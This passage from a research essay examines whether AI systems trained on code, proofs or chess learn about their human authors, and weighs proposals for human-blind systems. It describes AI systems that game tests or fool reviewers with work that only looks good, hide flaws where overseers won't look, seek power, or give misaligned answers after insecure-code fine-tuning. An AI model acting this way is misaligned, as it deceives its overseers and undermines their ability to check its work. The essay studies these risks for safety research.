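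In one experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used about 905,000 subtitle lines from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and the pronoun was missing from a fifth of the lines. Reading the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessing "I", the most frequent one, was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal states of six modern models, with up to 14 billion parameters, did hardly better. Larger models might do better.

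Cheng and Cotterell suggest that more positive findings, including those Andreas surveys, may come from cases where much of the meaning can be inferred from the words. Their suggestion makes Bender and Koller's conclusion look too strong as a general claim about text. Readers can learn little from a single subtitle about who is meant, but they may be able to infer most of what a programmer wanted from a program with informative names and comments.

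### A test with a fixed specification

A sensible answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, therefore propose two conditions for saying that a model understands a user's intent. Its responses should stay the same when only the wording changes, and they should change when the intent does. In tests of five models, larger ones usually responded more to intent, though the gains were uneven. But the prompts that differed in intent also made different requests, and a test of charitable reading has to keep the specification identical and change only the cues about who wrote it and why.

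A researcher could give a model the function name `sort_scores` and the order-only test, with one of three comments:

- "every score on this list wins a prize"
- "labels for the chart's axis"
- "stub so the build passes, real version tomorrow"

The prizes require repeated scores, the chart needs each score once, and the stub allows any output that is in order. If the model infers what the writer wants, its code should change with the comment. The code should stay the same if the model instead prefers the simplest program that passes the unchanged test, copies the most common sorting routine, or has a fixed habit of preserving data.

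Frequency can still predict a change if similar comments accompanied similar code in the training data, as "for the median" did in the table. The test therefore needs cues that the data hasn't paired with a particular solution. A developer who controls the data could remove every file that mentions prizes in connection with sorting and then test the model on prizes. Rewording each comment would show whether the model responds to the purpose or to a word such as "stub".

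Success with an unfamiliar cue would show that the model uses information about purposes, but that information might be about prizes rather than programmers. A researcher can test for knowledge of programmers by keeping the purpose fixed and changing a cue about skill, such as a comment saying that the writer started programming last week. If the code gets worse, the model has learned something about beginners. This is information about authors even if the model learned it from frequencies in its training data, so a frequency explanation doesn't always rule out an author model.

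If the output didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might lack the information, have it but not use it, or have a habit from post-training that overrides it. Running the test before and after post-training would help separate the last possibility from the others. Researchers have run versions of this test on code models, and the results bear on how much inferred intentions matter.

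### Keeping human solutions while removing their authors

If the frequency of sensible solutions in the training data explains most charitable reading, a developer could keep human-written solutions and discard much of the evidence about the people who wrote them. Removing comments and replacing informative names would leave a large body of working code in which sorting routines keep all their elements. A system trained on that code would be unlikely to return an empty list when asked to sort a full one. It would still have a human model in the broad sense, but a slight one. Program-repair tools that learn from human patches similarly rely on people's past solutions.

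Programmers who want something less common would more often get the wrong code. Without the name and comment, the best guess in the sorting example is to keep every score, which is wrong for the 35% who want each score once. They could say so in the specification, if they realised they needed to. A simplicity preference wouldn't help them, and feedback from raters would bring back some of the information about people that the developer had removed. The system would be most useful for routine functions, where most people want the same thing, and least useful for new kinds of software with no usual solution to copy.

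## The view that a human-blind system is possible and worth building

People have to check an AI system's work before they rely on it, and a system with a model of what they look for could pass the check with bad work. This was Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument in 2019 for research on systems without human models. They didn't consider their arguments decisive, but they thought researchers were neglecting the idea, because nearly all the practical safety proposals of the time relied on human models.

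### Checking the work of a system that knows its checkers

Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its transit network. Its engineers run the system on data for an imaginary city, then for some stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the engineers should trust the designs more if the system has modelled only transport. Such a system can't aim at looking good, so a design that looks good probably is good. A system that has also modelled people's approval may have found a design that merely appeals to the people judging it.

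To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose half the designs from each system are good, and the engineers review both systems' designs equally carefully. They approve 90% of the good designs from each system. They also approve 10% of the bad designs from the system that knows only about transport, and 60% of the bad designs from the system that knows what engineers check. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, for the transport-only system and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, for the other.

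Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They admit that removing human models wouldn't solve the problem completely, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until they stop seeing flaws tend to end up with flaws they can't see. But this pressure toward hidden flaws acts only when somebody rejects a design and changes the system, so they expect it to be weaker than pressure that acts throughout the system's own search for designs.

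The same argument applies to the sorting test that checks only the order of the output. A human-blind solver might pass it by returning an empty list, which any reviewer would notice. A solver that seeks approval and knows that reviewers try only short lists might return a routine that sorts short lists correctly but loses elements from long ones. On this argument, a human-blind system may give more wrong answers that pass the tests, but people would find its mistakes more easily.

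### When the system has a bug

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that a programming error does less harm in a system that knows little about people. An error can change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and the worst outcomes require knowledge of what people care about. In their example, a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective. A puzzle solver would then give wrong answers, but a system whose objective refers to human preferences would pursue what people most want to avoid.

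Later that year, OpenAI reported a mild accident of this kind. It was training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the model able to write fluently. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a system that predicts people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them, since it could predict which loopholes people will overlook. Other people might threaten a system that cares about human values in order to extract something from it. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims, though they consider the increase in this last risk small.

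### Hubinger's STEM AI

Hubinger's STEM AI, proposed the following year, is more concrete. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal computations, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The tools matter because a capable model might infer that somebody had set the problems.

Hubinger doubts that the restriction is enough. The best possible technical problem-solver would probably come into conflict with people, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. The hope is that the tools stop training from producing such a solver. But a model limited to permitted subjects could still create another model that reasons about forbidden ones. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, or ensuring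 that every such process evaluates its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. He thinks both would be easier if the model didn't model humans, because a model that represents agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

Hubinger also considers whether STEM AI could compete with other kinds of AI. A leading developer would need to be able to train it without losing the lead, which depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language. He considered this unclear in 2020, despite progress in theorem proving and protein folding. The finished system would also need to do the work people want from advanced AI. A system confined to technical problems would be no use for many jobs, but he thinks curing major illnesses or developing nanotechnology could be worth more than all of those jobs.

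A more serious drawback is that STEM AI couldn't help researchers make later systems safe, since that work involves thinking about people. None of his other ten proposals has this limitation. STEM AI might make things worse by providing technology for building more powerful AI without any better understanding of how to control it. He considers directing it towards projects that might help, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but isn't sure this would work.

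Hubinger doesn't say whether the model would train on people's solutions as well as on the problems. Published proofs would give it plenty of evidence about their authors. An automatic checker would give it much less, but the training would then miss anything the checker's specification omits.

### Moving the gaps away from the solver

Because it is difficult to turn vague tasks into correct specifications, Kumar and Garrabrant propose giving that step to people, or to tools that don't model people, and passing the solver only the finished specification. For the transit network, planners might decide how to weigh journey times, reliability and cost, and set limits on noise. The solver would receive a map, a table of expected journeys and a formula to maximise. It would still have some information about the residents, but mostly about when and where they travel.

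A human-blind tool could help with the specification too. If the sorting test checks only that the output is in order, the tool could search for the shortest program that passes and show it to the programmer. She would see `return []` and add the condition that the output must be a permutation of the input. She recognises the gap herself, so neither the tool nor the solver needs a model of why she objected.

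This works only while a person can understand what the tool finds. A programmer can immediately see what is wrong with `return []`, but a flaw in a transit plan might take months of use to appear. Sosso and colleagues found in the CLEVER benchmark that people make many mistakes even for short functions.

Human preferences can also enter through the tools. Kumar and Garrabrant would like ways to measure a system's side effects that don't depend on people. A commenter on their post objected that any such measure has to ignore some changes, such as the passing of time, and that designers generally choose which changes to ignore based on what people value. Another commenter replied that the aim was to avoid particular dangers, not to be independent of people for its own sake. A definition of independence that allows only the concepts of fundamental physics is the wrong one.

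### The conversation between Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant returned to the subject two years later in a conversation with Shah, who had argued that a useful system needs many bits of information about what people want. Garrabrant suggested that a system without human models might be able to do advanced scientific work, that it might be safer than one with them, and that its work might be enough to prevent a catastrophe from AI. He thought the chance of all three being true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more doubtful about each.

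Shah and Garrabrant disagreed at first about where a system's models of humans come from. Shah thought the task mattered much more than who provides the feedback, so on his 0-to-10 scale of human modelling, a physics system would score lower than a marketing system even if people trained both. Garrabrant answered that it matters what the feedback is about. A mathematician who comments on each step of a proof reveals a good deal about how mathematicians think, while a program that accepts or rejects the finished proof reveals little about anyone.

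Shah accepted this for technical subjects. He guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. In sales or marketing, where the task already contains so much of that information, he guessed that feedback would add perhaps 1%. But developers can't avoid the problem by rewarding results instead, because a system might then reach correct answers by reasoning that nobody understands. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution to discover how to reason. He thought its dangers were different enough from those of learning from people for researchers to study both, but he didn't claim to know which was more dangerous.

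His main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019. He now emphasised how hard it is to see what a system is doing. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was modelling its overseers to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it gets harder when the permitted behaviour is close to manipulation.

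Shah's example of superhuman scientific work done without modeling humans was AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It trains on shapes measured in laboratories, and its task matches its designers' intent almost exactly, because they want the protein's real shape. *Risk Overview of AI in Bio Research* considers the risks from such systems very low, partly because they have no incentive to model agents. Such systems can also be large. Tech Policy Press reports that ESM3-large, a model that works with protein sequences instead of human text, used 10²⁴ computing operations in training.

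Gaps in the user's request matter again when a system designs a protein instead of predicting its shape. *Risk Overview of AI in Bio Research* lists designing proteins from a user's request among the riskiest directions for AlphaFold's successors. Someone who asks for a protein that binds to a certain receptor presumably also wants it not to be poisonous, but may not think to say so.

AlphaFold is also weak evidence about systems that learn from proofs or code. Researchers chose which proteins to measure, but proteins aren't human writing, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show that a system can learn from human writing without learning about the writers.

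Shah still doubted that developers would teach systems scientific reasoning in general without having them learn it from people. Garrabrant replied that researchers could build in what they know about good decision-making without having a system imitate anyone. Shah thought this would help a bit. Ho (2026) argues in *Building an AI Polymath* that a single model could combine data and knowledge from across the natural sciences. Such a model would be far broader than AlphaFold, so AlphaFold's narrowness seems less likely to be permanent. But combining many kinds of data is only part of scientific reasoning, and scientists record much of their knowledge in papers that a human-blind system would have to avoid.

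Shah and Garrabrant agreed that the approach has a limit. Shah thought it was relatively safe for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, because such a system couldn't carry out a plan against them without understanding them. But a far more capable system might seek more resources, start studying its surroundings and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant said he wouldn't want to use the approach forever.

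### Three standards of human-blindness

Proponents could mean three different things by a system without human models:

- **No information:** nothing in the system helps to predict what people want, believe or do.
- **No manipulation:** the system may have some information about people, but too little to manipulate them.
- **No use:** the system may have information about people, but its behaviour doesn't depend on it.

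A system with an author model always violates the no-information standard, but so does almost any useful system. Kumar and Garrabrant don't seem to expect to meet the standard, since they concede that even puzzles contain traces of their designers.

Whether a system meets the no-manipulation standard depends on what its author model contains. Inferring from the comment "for the median" that a programmer wants to keep repeated scores hardly helps a system deceive her, but being able to predict which faults she will miss might. A reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post argued similarly that a simple model predicting which crimes detectives will solve contains information about people, but nobody would think it close to committing the perfect crime. Hubinger seems to have this standard in mind when he says that STEM AI would be much less able to trick people than a system with complex models of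 them.

A system meets the no-use standard if its model of the author doesn't affect its output. It can contain the information that a programmer is a beginner, for example, as long as it would write the same code for an expert.

| Example of an author model | No information | No manipulation | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that the writer is a beginner, with no effect on the code | Violates | Meets | Meets |
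| Keeps repeated scores because the writer wants a median | Violates | Probably meets | Violates |
| Hides faults where the writer won't look | Violates | Violates | Violates |

Kumar and Garrabrant's two main arguments favour different standards. Audits stay independent as long as the system doesn't use what it knows about its auditors. This standard gives less protection against bugs, since a bug might make the system start using information it previously ignored.

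Only the no-manipulation standard lets a system use an author model to read charitably. But Garrabrant thinks nobody can check that standard, because an overseer would have to distinguish harmless modelling of people from manipulation. If he is right, developers who want to verify that a system is safe have to forbid author models even where they would help, and find another way to deal with gaps.

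### Models that have already read the internet

An obvious objection to STEM AI is that AI development took a different path, since the leading language models have learned from a large part of the internet, including a great deal about people. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that developers should decide early whether a system will model people. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* argued in 2026 that computing costs and earlier choices will limit developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs, and that the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of today's models. Shah had made a related objection to the original post, arguing that giving up human models reduces performance, so the plan needs either strong global coordination or one developer far ahead of the rest.

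The best reply is that this is a prediction about what developers will do, and nothing prevents them from starting again with different data. They could use existing models to prepare it. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this might work in a single international project with no competitors and unlimited time. It advises against training directly on biology or physics papers, because they mention a larger world and "shadow lots of facts about the human authors". Instead, a weak AI would translate the papers into bare scientific facts, and a new system would learn only from those. The project would stop at the first warning sign.

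MIRI would prefer that nobody try this, and thinks very few people could run such a project responsibly. It also expects a system that keeps improving at medicine to become more intelligent in general and to infer what the world beyond medicine is like, so the project could continue only up to a point. Its reply therefore supports the claim that a system with much less knowledge of people is possible, but not that developers should build one now.

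MIRI also lists computer programming, along with human psychology and game theory, as a subject likely to make a system dangerous sooner than medicine would. Programming is on the list because a system that understands it could help build more powerful AI, whether or not it learns anything about the people who wrote its examples. A system trained only on code could therefore be completely human-blind and MIRI would still not want anyone to build it.

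Other safety researchers would keep the information about authors. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* proposes a system that learns from statements labelled with their sources, so that it can distinguish "Newton has an apple" from the fact that Newton said so. The system would use those sources to estimate what is true, so removing information about authors would make its estimates worse. LawZero hopes the system will be safe because it has no goals, however much it learns about people.

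## Whether a model trained on one narrow kind of record learns about the people behind it

The written record of a chess game is a list of moves with no comments or informative names, so a model trained only on such lists can learn about the players only from how they play. A researcher can check what the model has learned against the players' ratings without ever showing it those ratings. Andreas could make the same kind of check with his toy encyclopedia, but he had invented its authors, while the chess players are real.

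### Karvonen's chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks, one with 16 layers and one with eight, on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Both started from random weights and were trained only to predict the next character in the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on), from a vocabulary of 32 characters. Karvonen did not give them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

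The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won more games than it lost against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying old games. Linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

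A network could do all this by tracking the board, without learning anything about players. But estimating how good a player is should improve its predictions further. Suppose that in some position strong players find the best move 80% of the time and weak players 30%. A network trained on equal numbers of both, and using only the position, should give the best move a probability of 55%. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the player is weak, a network that also uses those moves should lower the probability to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%, or 35%.

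Karvonen therefore trained a probe to predict the white player's rating from the network's internal state between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The difference is modest partly because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close. He then tried the easier task of telling players below 1550 from players above 2050. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% against the weaker one. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller.

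On an untrained copy of the larger network, the same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time. An untrained network has learned nothing about chess, but its internal state still depends on the moves it has just read, so the probe can learn that some patterns in those moves go with strong or weak play. Comparing the trained network's 90.5% with the 50% expected from guessing would therefore overstate what the network had learned. Training the network reduces the probe's error rate by about two thirds, from 30.7% to 9.5%.

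### Changing the network's estimate of skill

To find out whether the network uses its estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged its internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a "skill vector", a list of 512 numbers. He then changed the network's internal state as it played:

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the original state, v is the skill vector and α sets the size and direction of the change. A positive α should make the network play as if the players were stronger, and a negative one as if they were weaker. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters, so he used values that kept more than 98% of its moves legal.

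The networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting in each condition. Some games started normally, and others started after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
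| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The fall from 69.6% to 11.9% is weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more informative, because interference unrelated to skill would be unlikely to improve its play so much. Adding the vector made little difference in games from the standard starting position. Karvonen suggests that the network had little unused skill there, because the average player in its training data, rated about 1690, was already better than it was.

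He also suggests that the network plays poorly after twenty random moves because they look like a game between two terrible players, who would usually go on to make more bad moves. The network may be predicting those moves even though it could play better. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as the work of weak players. The positions themselves are unlikely to explain the low win rate, because random moves damage Stockfish's position as well as the network's.

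This is probably part of the explanation, but the probe was trained on games between people and can only output "weak" or "strong", so it has to label even a meaningless game as one or the other. The network may also play badly because it was trained on few positions like these, and even with the vector it did much worse than from the standard position. The skill vector also contains every average difference between strong and weak players' games, including any difference in the positions they tend to reach. A vector taken from the probe, which Karvonen had trained to separate players by rating, raised the win rate almost as much, to 42.2%, but the probe might rely on some of the same differences.

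If Karvonen is right, this is a real case of a network predicting an author instead of doing what the author wants. Even a terrible player wants to win, but the network continues the game as that player would.

### Games with no players to infer

Karvonen's work followed an experiment with Othello, a simpler board game in which players capture each other's discs. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Probes could read the board from the second network's internal state with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers edited that state to change a disc's colour, the network's predictions changed to match the new board.

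In a random game, the board and whose turn it is determine the probabilities of the next move:

p(next move | all earlier moves) = p(next move | board, whose turn it is).

A network that tracks the board can therefore predict as well as possible, so the argument from prediction is no reason to expect it to represent a player. In games between people, the board alone is not enough for the best prediction, because the earlier moves also contain evidence about how good the players are. Two games can reach the same position, one of them after many mistakes, and a given next move may be more likely in one than in the other.

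This contrast comes from reasoning about the data, since Li and colleagues probed only for the board. Nobody seems to have checked whether the championship network learned anything about its players. Comparing the two networks' play doesn't help much. The championship network chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, but it had seen far fewer games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes versions of these datasets with about 180 times as many random games as championship games. Karvonen suspected that the shortage of data was the problem, and his chess networks learned the board almost perfectly from many more human games. A better comparison would use equal numbers of human and random chess games and probe both networks for the same information.

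The Othello result shows that a network can learn the structure of a field from data with no human decisions in it. Jin and Rinard's model learned from random robot programs in a similar way. But nothing in the Othello network's training taught it to play well, because the random games contained no examples of anyone trying to win and the network, unlike a system that learns by playing against itself, got no reward for winning.

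### When the network is told the rating

Maia-2, another chess network, predicts the move that a person of a given rating would make. It receives the position and each player's rating band, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Because it is given the ratings, it can show how a network uses information about an author, but not whether a network would learn to represent skill without them.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether Maia-2, when it imitates a weak player, stops representing the threats a beginner would miss, or represents them and chooses a bad move anyway. They tested it on 172 facts that a simple program can work out from the board, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces. Linear probes read these facts from Maia-2's internal state with an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly changed between the 11 rating settings. Even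 probes trained at the highest setting scored about 93% at the lowest.

The moves changed much more. The researchers selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. On positions not used in the retraining, Maia-2's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200. Accuracy reached 80.0% even when the output layer was trained only on internal states from the highest setting. Much of the information needed to choose the best move must therefore have been present in the internal state when Maia-2 was imitating a beginner.

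These figures don't describe Maia-2's play in general, because the researchers chose positions where the move improves with rating. That is also why the starting figure is so low. They also trained a separate output layer for each of 71 types of position, such as those with a threat to a particular square, and tested it on the same type. An output layer trained for one type usually did worse than the original on the others, so this didn't produce a single expert player. The experiment also doesn't show where Maia-2's deliberate weakness comes from, because the rating enters earlier in the network and the output layer never receives it directly.

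In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues changed the internal state instead. Strengthening features associated with a particular threat raised accuracy below 1200 to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

If code models work similarly, a model that imitates a beginner's faulty sorting routine may still contain much of the information needed to write a correct one. Post-training would then need to change how the model uses that information, which might be easier than teaching it to sort. But the experiment tested only facts about the current board in chess, not longer plans, and the researchers don't claim that language models imitate weak authors in the same way.

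### Readable information and used information

Maia-2 can fail to act on information that a probe can read from the network. When the model, at its lowest skill setting, chooses a move that leaves a threatened piece undefended, a probe can usually detect the threat.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model that writes code. Probes could recognise 24 elements of a programming language from the model's internal state with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer. For some of these elements, switching off the parts of the network most specific to them made no difference to the model's behaviour. The model may not use the information, or the method may have missed weaker or more widely spread signals.

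Karvonen's skill vector is therefore stronger evidence than his probe, though it doesn't show that the network needs information about skill to play well.

Skill is also different from intention. Nearly everyone who plays a rated game wants to win it, and the rules define winning completely, so a network has little to learn about what players want. Chess has no close equivalent of the order-only sorting test, which doesn't show whether the programmer wants repeated scores kept.

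A closer test would use players with different aims. Some need only a draw, and a few lose on purpose to lower their ratings. A network that could tell deliberate losses from honest mistakes would have learned something about intention.

### What is missing for code and proofs

A search found no comparable test on a model trained only on code or only on proofs. The closest studies each lack something that made Karvonen's test informative.

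Programs contain enough evidence to identify the people who wrote them. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 14 models that turn a program into a list of numbers, then trained probes on those numbers to identify which of 50 contestants in a programming competition had written it. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.99, depending on the model and the programming language. But the best models were general-purpose ones trained on more than code, and Sun and colleagues report no score for an untrained network.

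The models that were best at recognising authors tended to be worse at recognising what kind of algorithm a program used. The probes may have relied mostly on habits such as naming and layout. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) describes one programmer who often uses the keyword `int` and another who regularly writes comments that begin with `//`. Such habits can identify a programmer without revealing anything about what she wanted her program to do.

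Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, came closer to the chess experiment. They trained language models on the successive versions of programs that students wrote on a teaching website, and the models learned a separate vector for each student. Probes could use these vectors to predict how often a student's edits moved away from the program the student finished with. When a program failed to run, giving the model a strong student's vector made it more likely to end with a working program, but also made the result less like what the original student went on to write.

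These models used information about students. But Ross and colleagues gave them the identity of the student who wrote each program, just as Maia-2's developers gave it the players' ratings, and the models had already been trained on ordinary text. Programming contests rate entrants much as chess does, so a researcher could adapt Karvonen's experiment to code. The researcher would train a network from scratch on contest programs without comments or ratings, probe it for the programmer's rating, and compare it with an untrained network.

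For proofs, the closest example is a small model from *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), trained only on proofs from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The model took each proof as a sequence of steps and learned to fill in missing ones. Mendoza-Smith was studying whether proofs that depend on the axiom of choice look different from those that don't. To make sure individual style didn't explain the difference, he matched almost all the proofs to 446 authors. He didn't test whether the model could tell the authors apart, although he had the labels to do it.

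A test of this kind would have to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the subject. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that the mix of steps in proofs written by OpenAI's systems differed from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differed from the rest of the library. This suggests that the kind of author affects a proof, but the comparison didn't control for subject. *Lean Census* (2026) reports that areas within Mathlib differ by a factor of 17 in how often proofs state intermediate claims, and suggests that a collection's purpose may affect its proofs as much as who wrote them.

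Individual authors may also be hard to identify in Mathlib. Its contributors have reworked it over many years, so several people may have written the current version of a proof. Many of the proofs are short, too. At least half of those in Mendoza-Smith's sample have four steps or fewer, whereas Karvonen's probe was applied to chess players after at least 25 turns of play.

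## Whether inferred intentions change what code models write

Karvonen's chess network seems to have played badly after a bad start because it was continuing the game as a weak player would. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar effect in code written by Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. One experiment tested whether bugs earlier in a file make Codex write worse code than it can.

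### Codex and the buggy prompt

Chen and colleagues used 158 short programming problems, each with a description, a correct solution and a set of tests. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs once too often or a single mistyped character. They then gave Codex three solved problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, followed by the description of a new problem. For comparison, they also gave it new problems without solved examples. In some prompts, they added a comment before the new problem instructing Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

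Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The comment helped a little but didn't close the gap. The gap may have widened because larger models gained more from the correct solutions, rather than because they wrote more bugs.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was failing to do what the user wanted, not just lacking the skill. Codex wrote better code when its prompt contained correct solutions, which showed that it could do better. They assumed that it could also tell when a user wanted correct code, because a little extra training would teach it to recognise a comment asking for it. This assumption is the weaker part of the argument, because a model that could learn to recognise an instruction may not have understood it before that training.

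Codex might also have written worse code after buggy solutions merely because they were unlike its training data, since models often do badly on unfamiliar input. If so, its better code after correct solutions doesn't show what it could have done after buggy ones. Chen and colleagues thought unfamiliarity was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, in programs that often run without errors but give wrong answers. Their reply is plausible but indirect. Prompts that were equally unusual but free of bugs would have been a better test.

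If a real programmer had written the file, the comment would state her purpose and the three buggy solutions would show her skill. As with the beginner's sorting routine, predicting her next function and reading her charitably lead to different code. A faithful prediction would include her faults even though the comment states what she wants, and Codex's results are closer to this than to a charitable reading.

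But Codex may not have represented an author at all. The three buggy solutions in the file are evidence of a careless programmer, but they are also examples to copy. Codex couldn't have copied the bugs word for word, because each solution was to a different problem, but it could have picked up a habit such as running loops once too often. Looking at the kinds of bug it wrote is one way to tell the two explanations apart, because a careless programmer makes many kinds of mistake, whereas copying should mostly reproduce the kinds already in the file.

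### Whether newer models do the same

The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, so its results are a poor guide to current models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and reports that some of these trends reversed in even larger models.

Two later experiments show how hard it is to interpret a buggy completion. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models by giving them the first part of a function to finish. The finished functions passed the tests 41.1–54.9% of the time when the first part was sound, and 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. But in some cases the models wrote the same ending either way, which can't work if the first part is wrong. In those cases they had failed to react to the bug, rather than imitating a careless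 author.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, used 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to each faulty line and asked them to continue. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. The models may have predicted the mistakes from the preceding code, or they may have memorised the faulty versions, which had been public for years.

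*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on five recent coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit a project's files. The researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project, at a place where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, and described what the missing piece should do. Similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version and mostly had the same kind of flaw in the other. Each agent attempted both versions of 20 such tasks five times.

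The share of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure, and 35.4 points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. As with Codex, warnings helped only partly. The gap was still 11 to 32 points when the researchers told the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code or reminded them about security.

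In other tasks, the agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. But insecure neighbours made little consistent difference when their kinds of flaws didn't apply to the new application. When Sun and colleagues made the neighbours insecure in only one way, the agents mainly introduced more flaws of that kind.

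If the agents had inferred that careless people wrote the project and then imitated them, any kind of insecure code in the project should have made the agents' own code less secure in general. The results look more like the agents copied a pattern where it applied. They might still have estimated the programmers' skill but learned in post-training not to act on that estimate.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own insecure code from the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the flaw they had copied about 70% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project in about 76% of their answers. A model's explanation of its own output may not describe what produced it, but these explanations agree with the experiment. Developers usually want new code to match the rest of a project, so the agents may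 have been right about that but missed that the developer would also want the code to be secure.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

An agent can copy a nearby flaw without any information about why someone left it there. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, provides stronger evidence that purpose matters. Marks and colleagues explain the main experiment by saying that insecure code suggests a malicious or incompetent character.

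Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone permission to change the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans. Another instance of GPT-4o graded the answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Weaker models showed almost none of it, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

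They used three controls to find out what caused it:

- **Secure code.** Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough.
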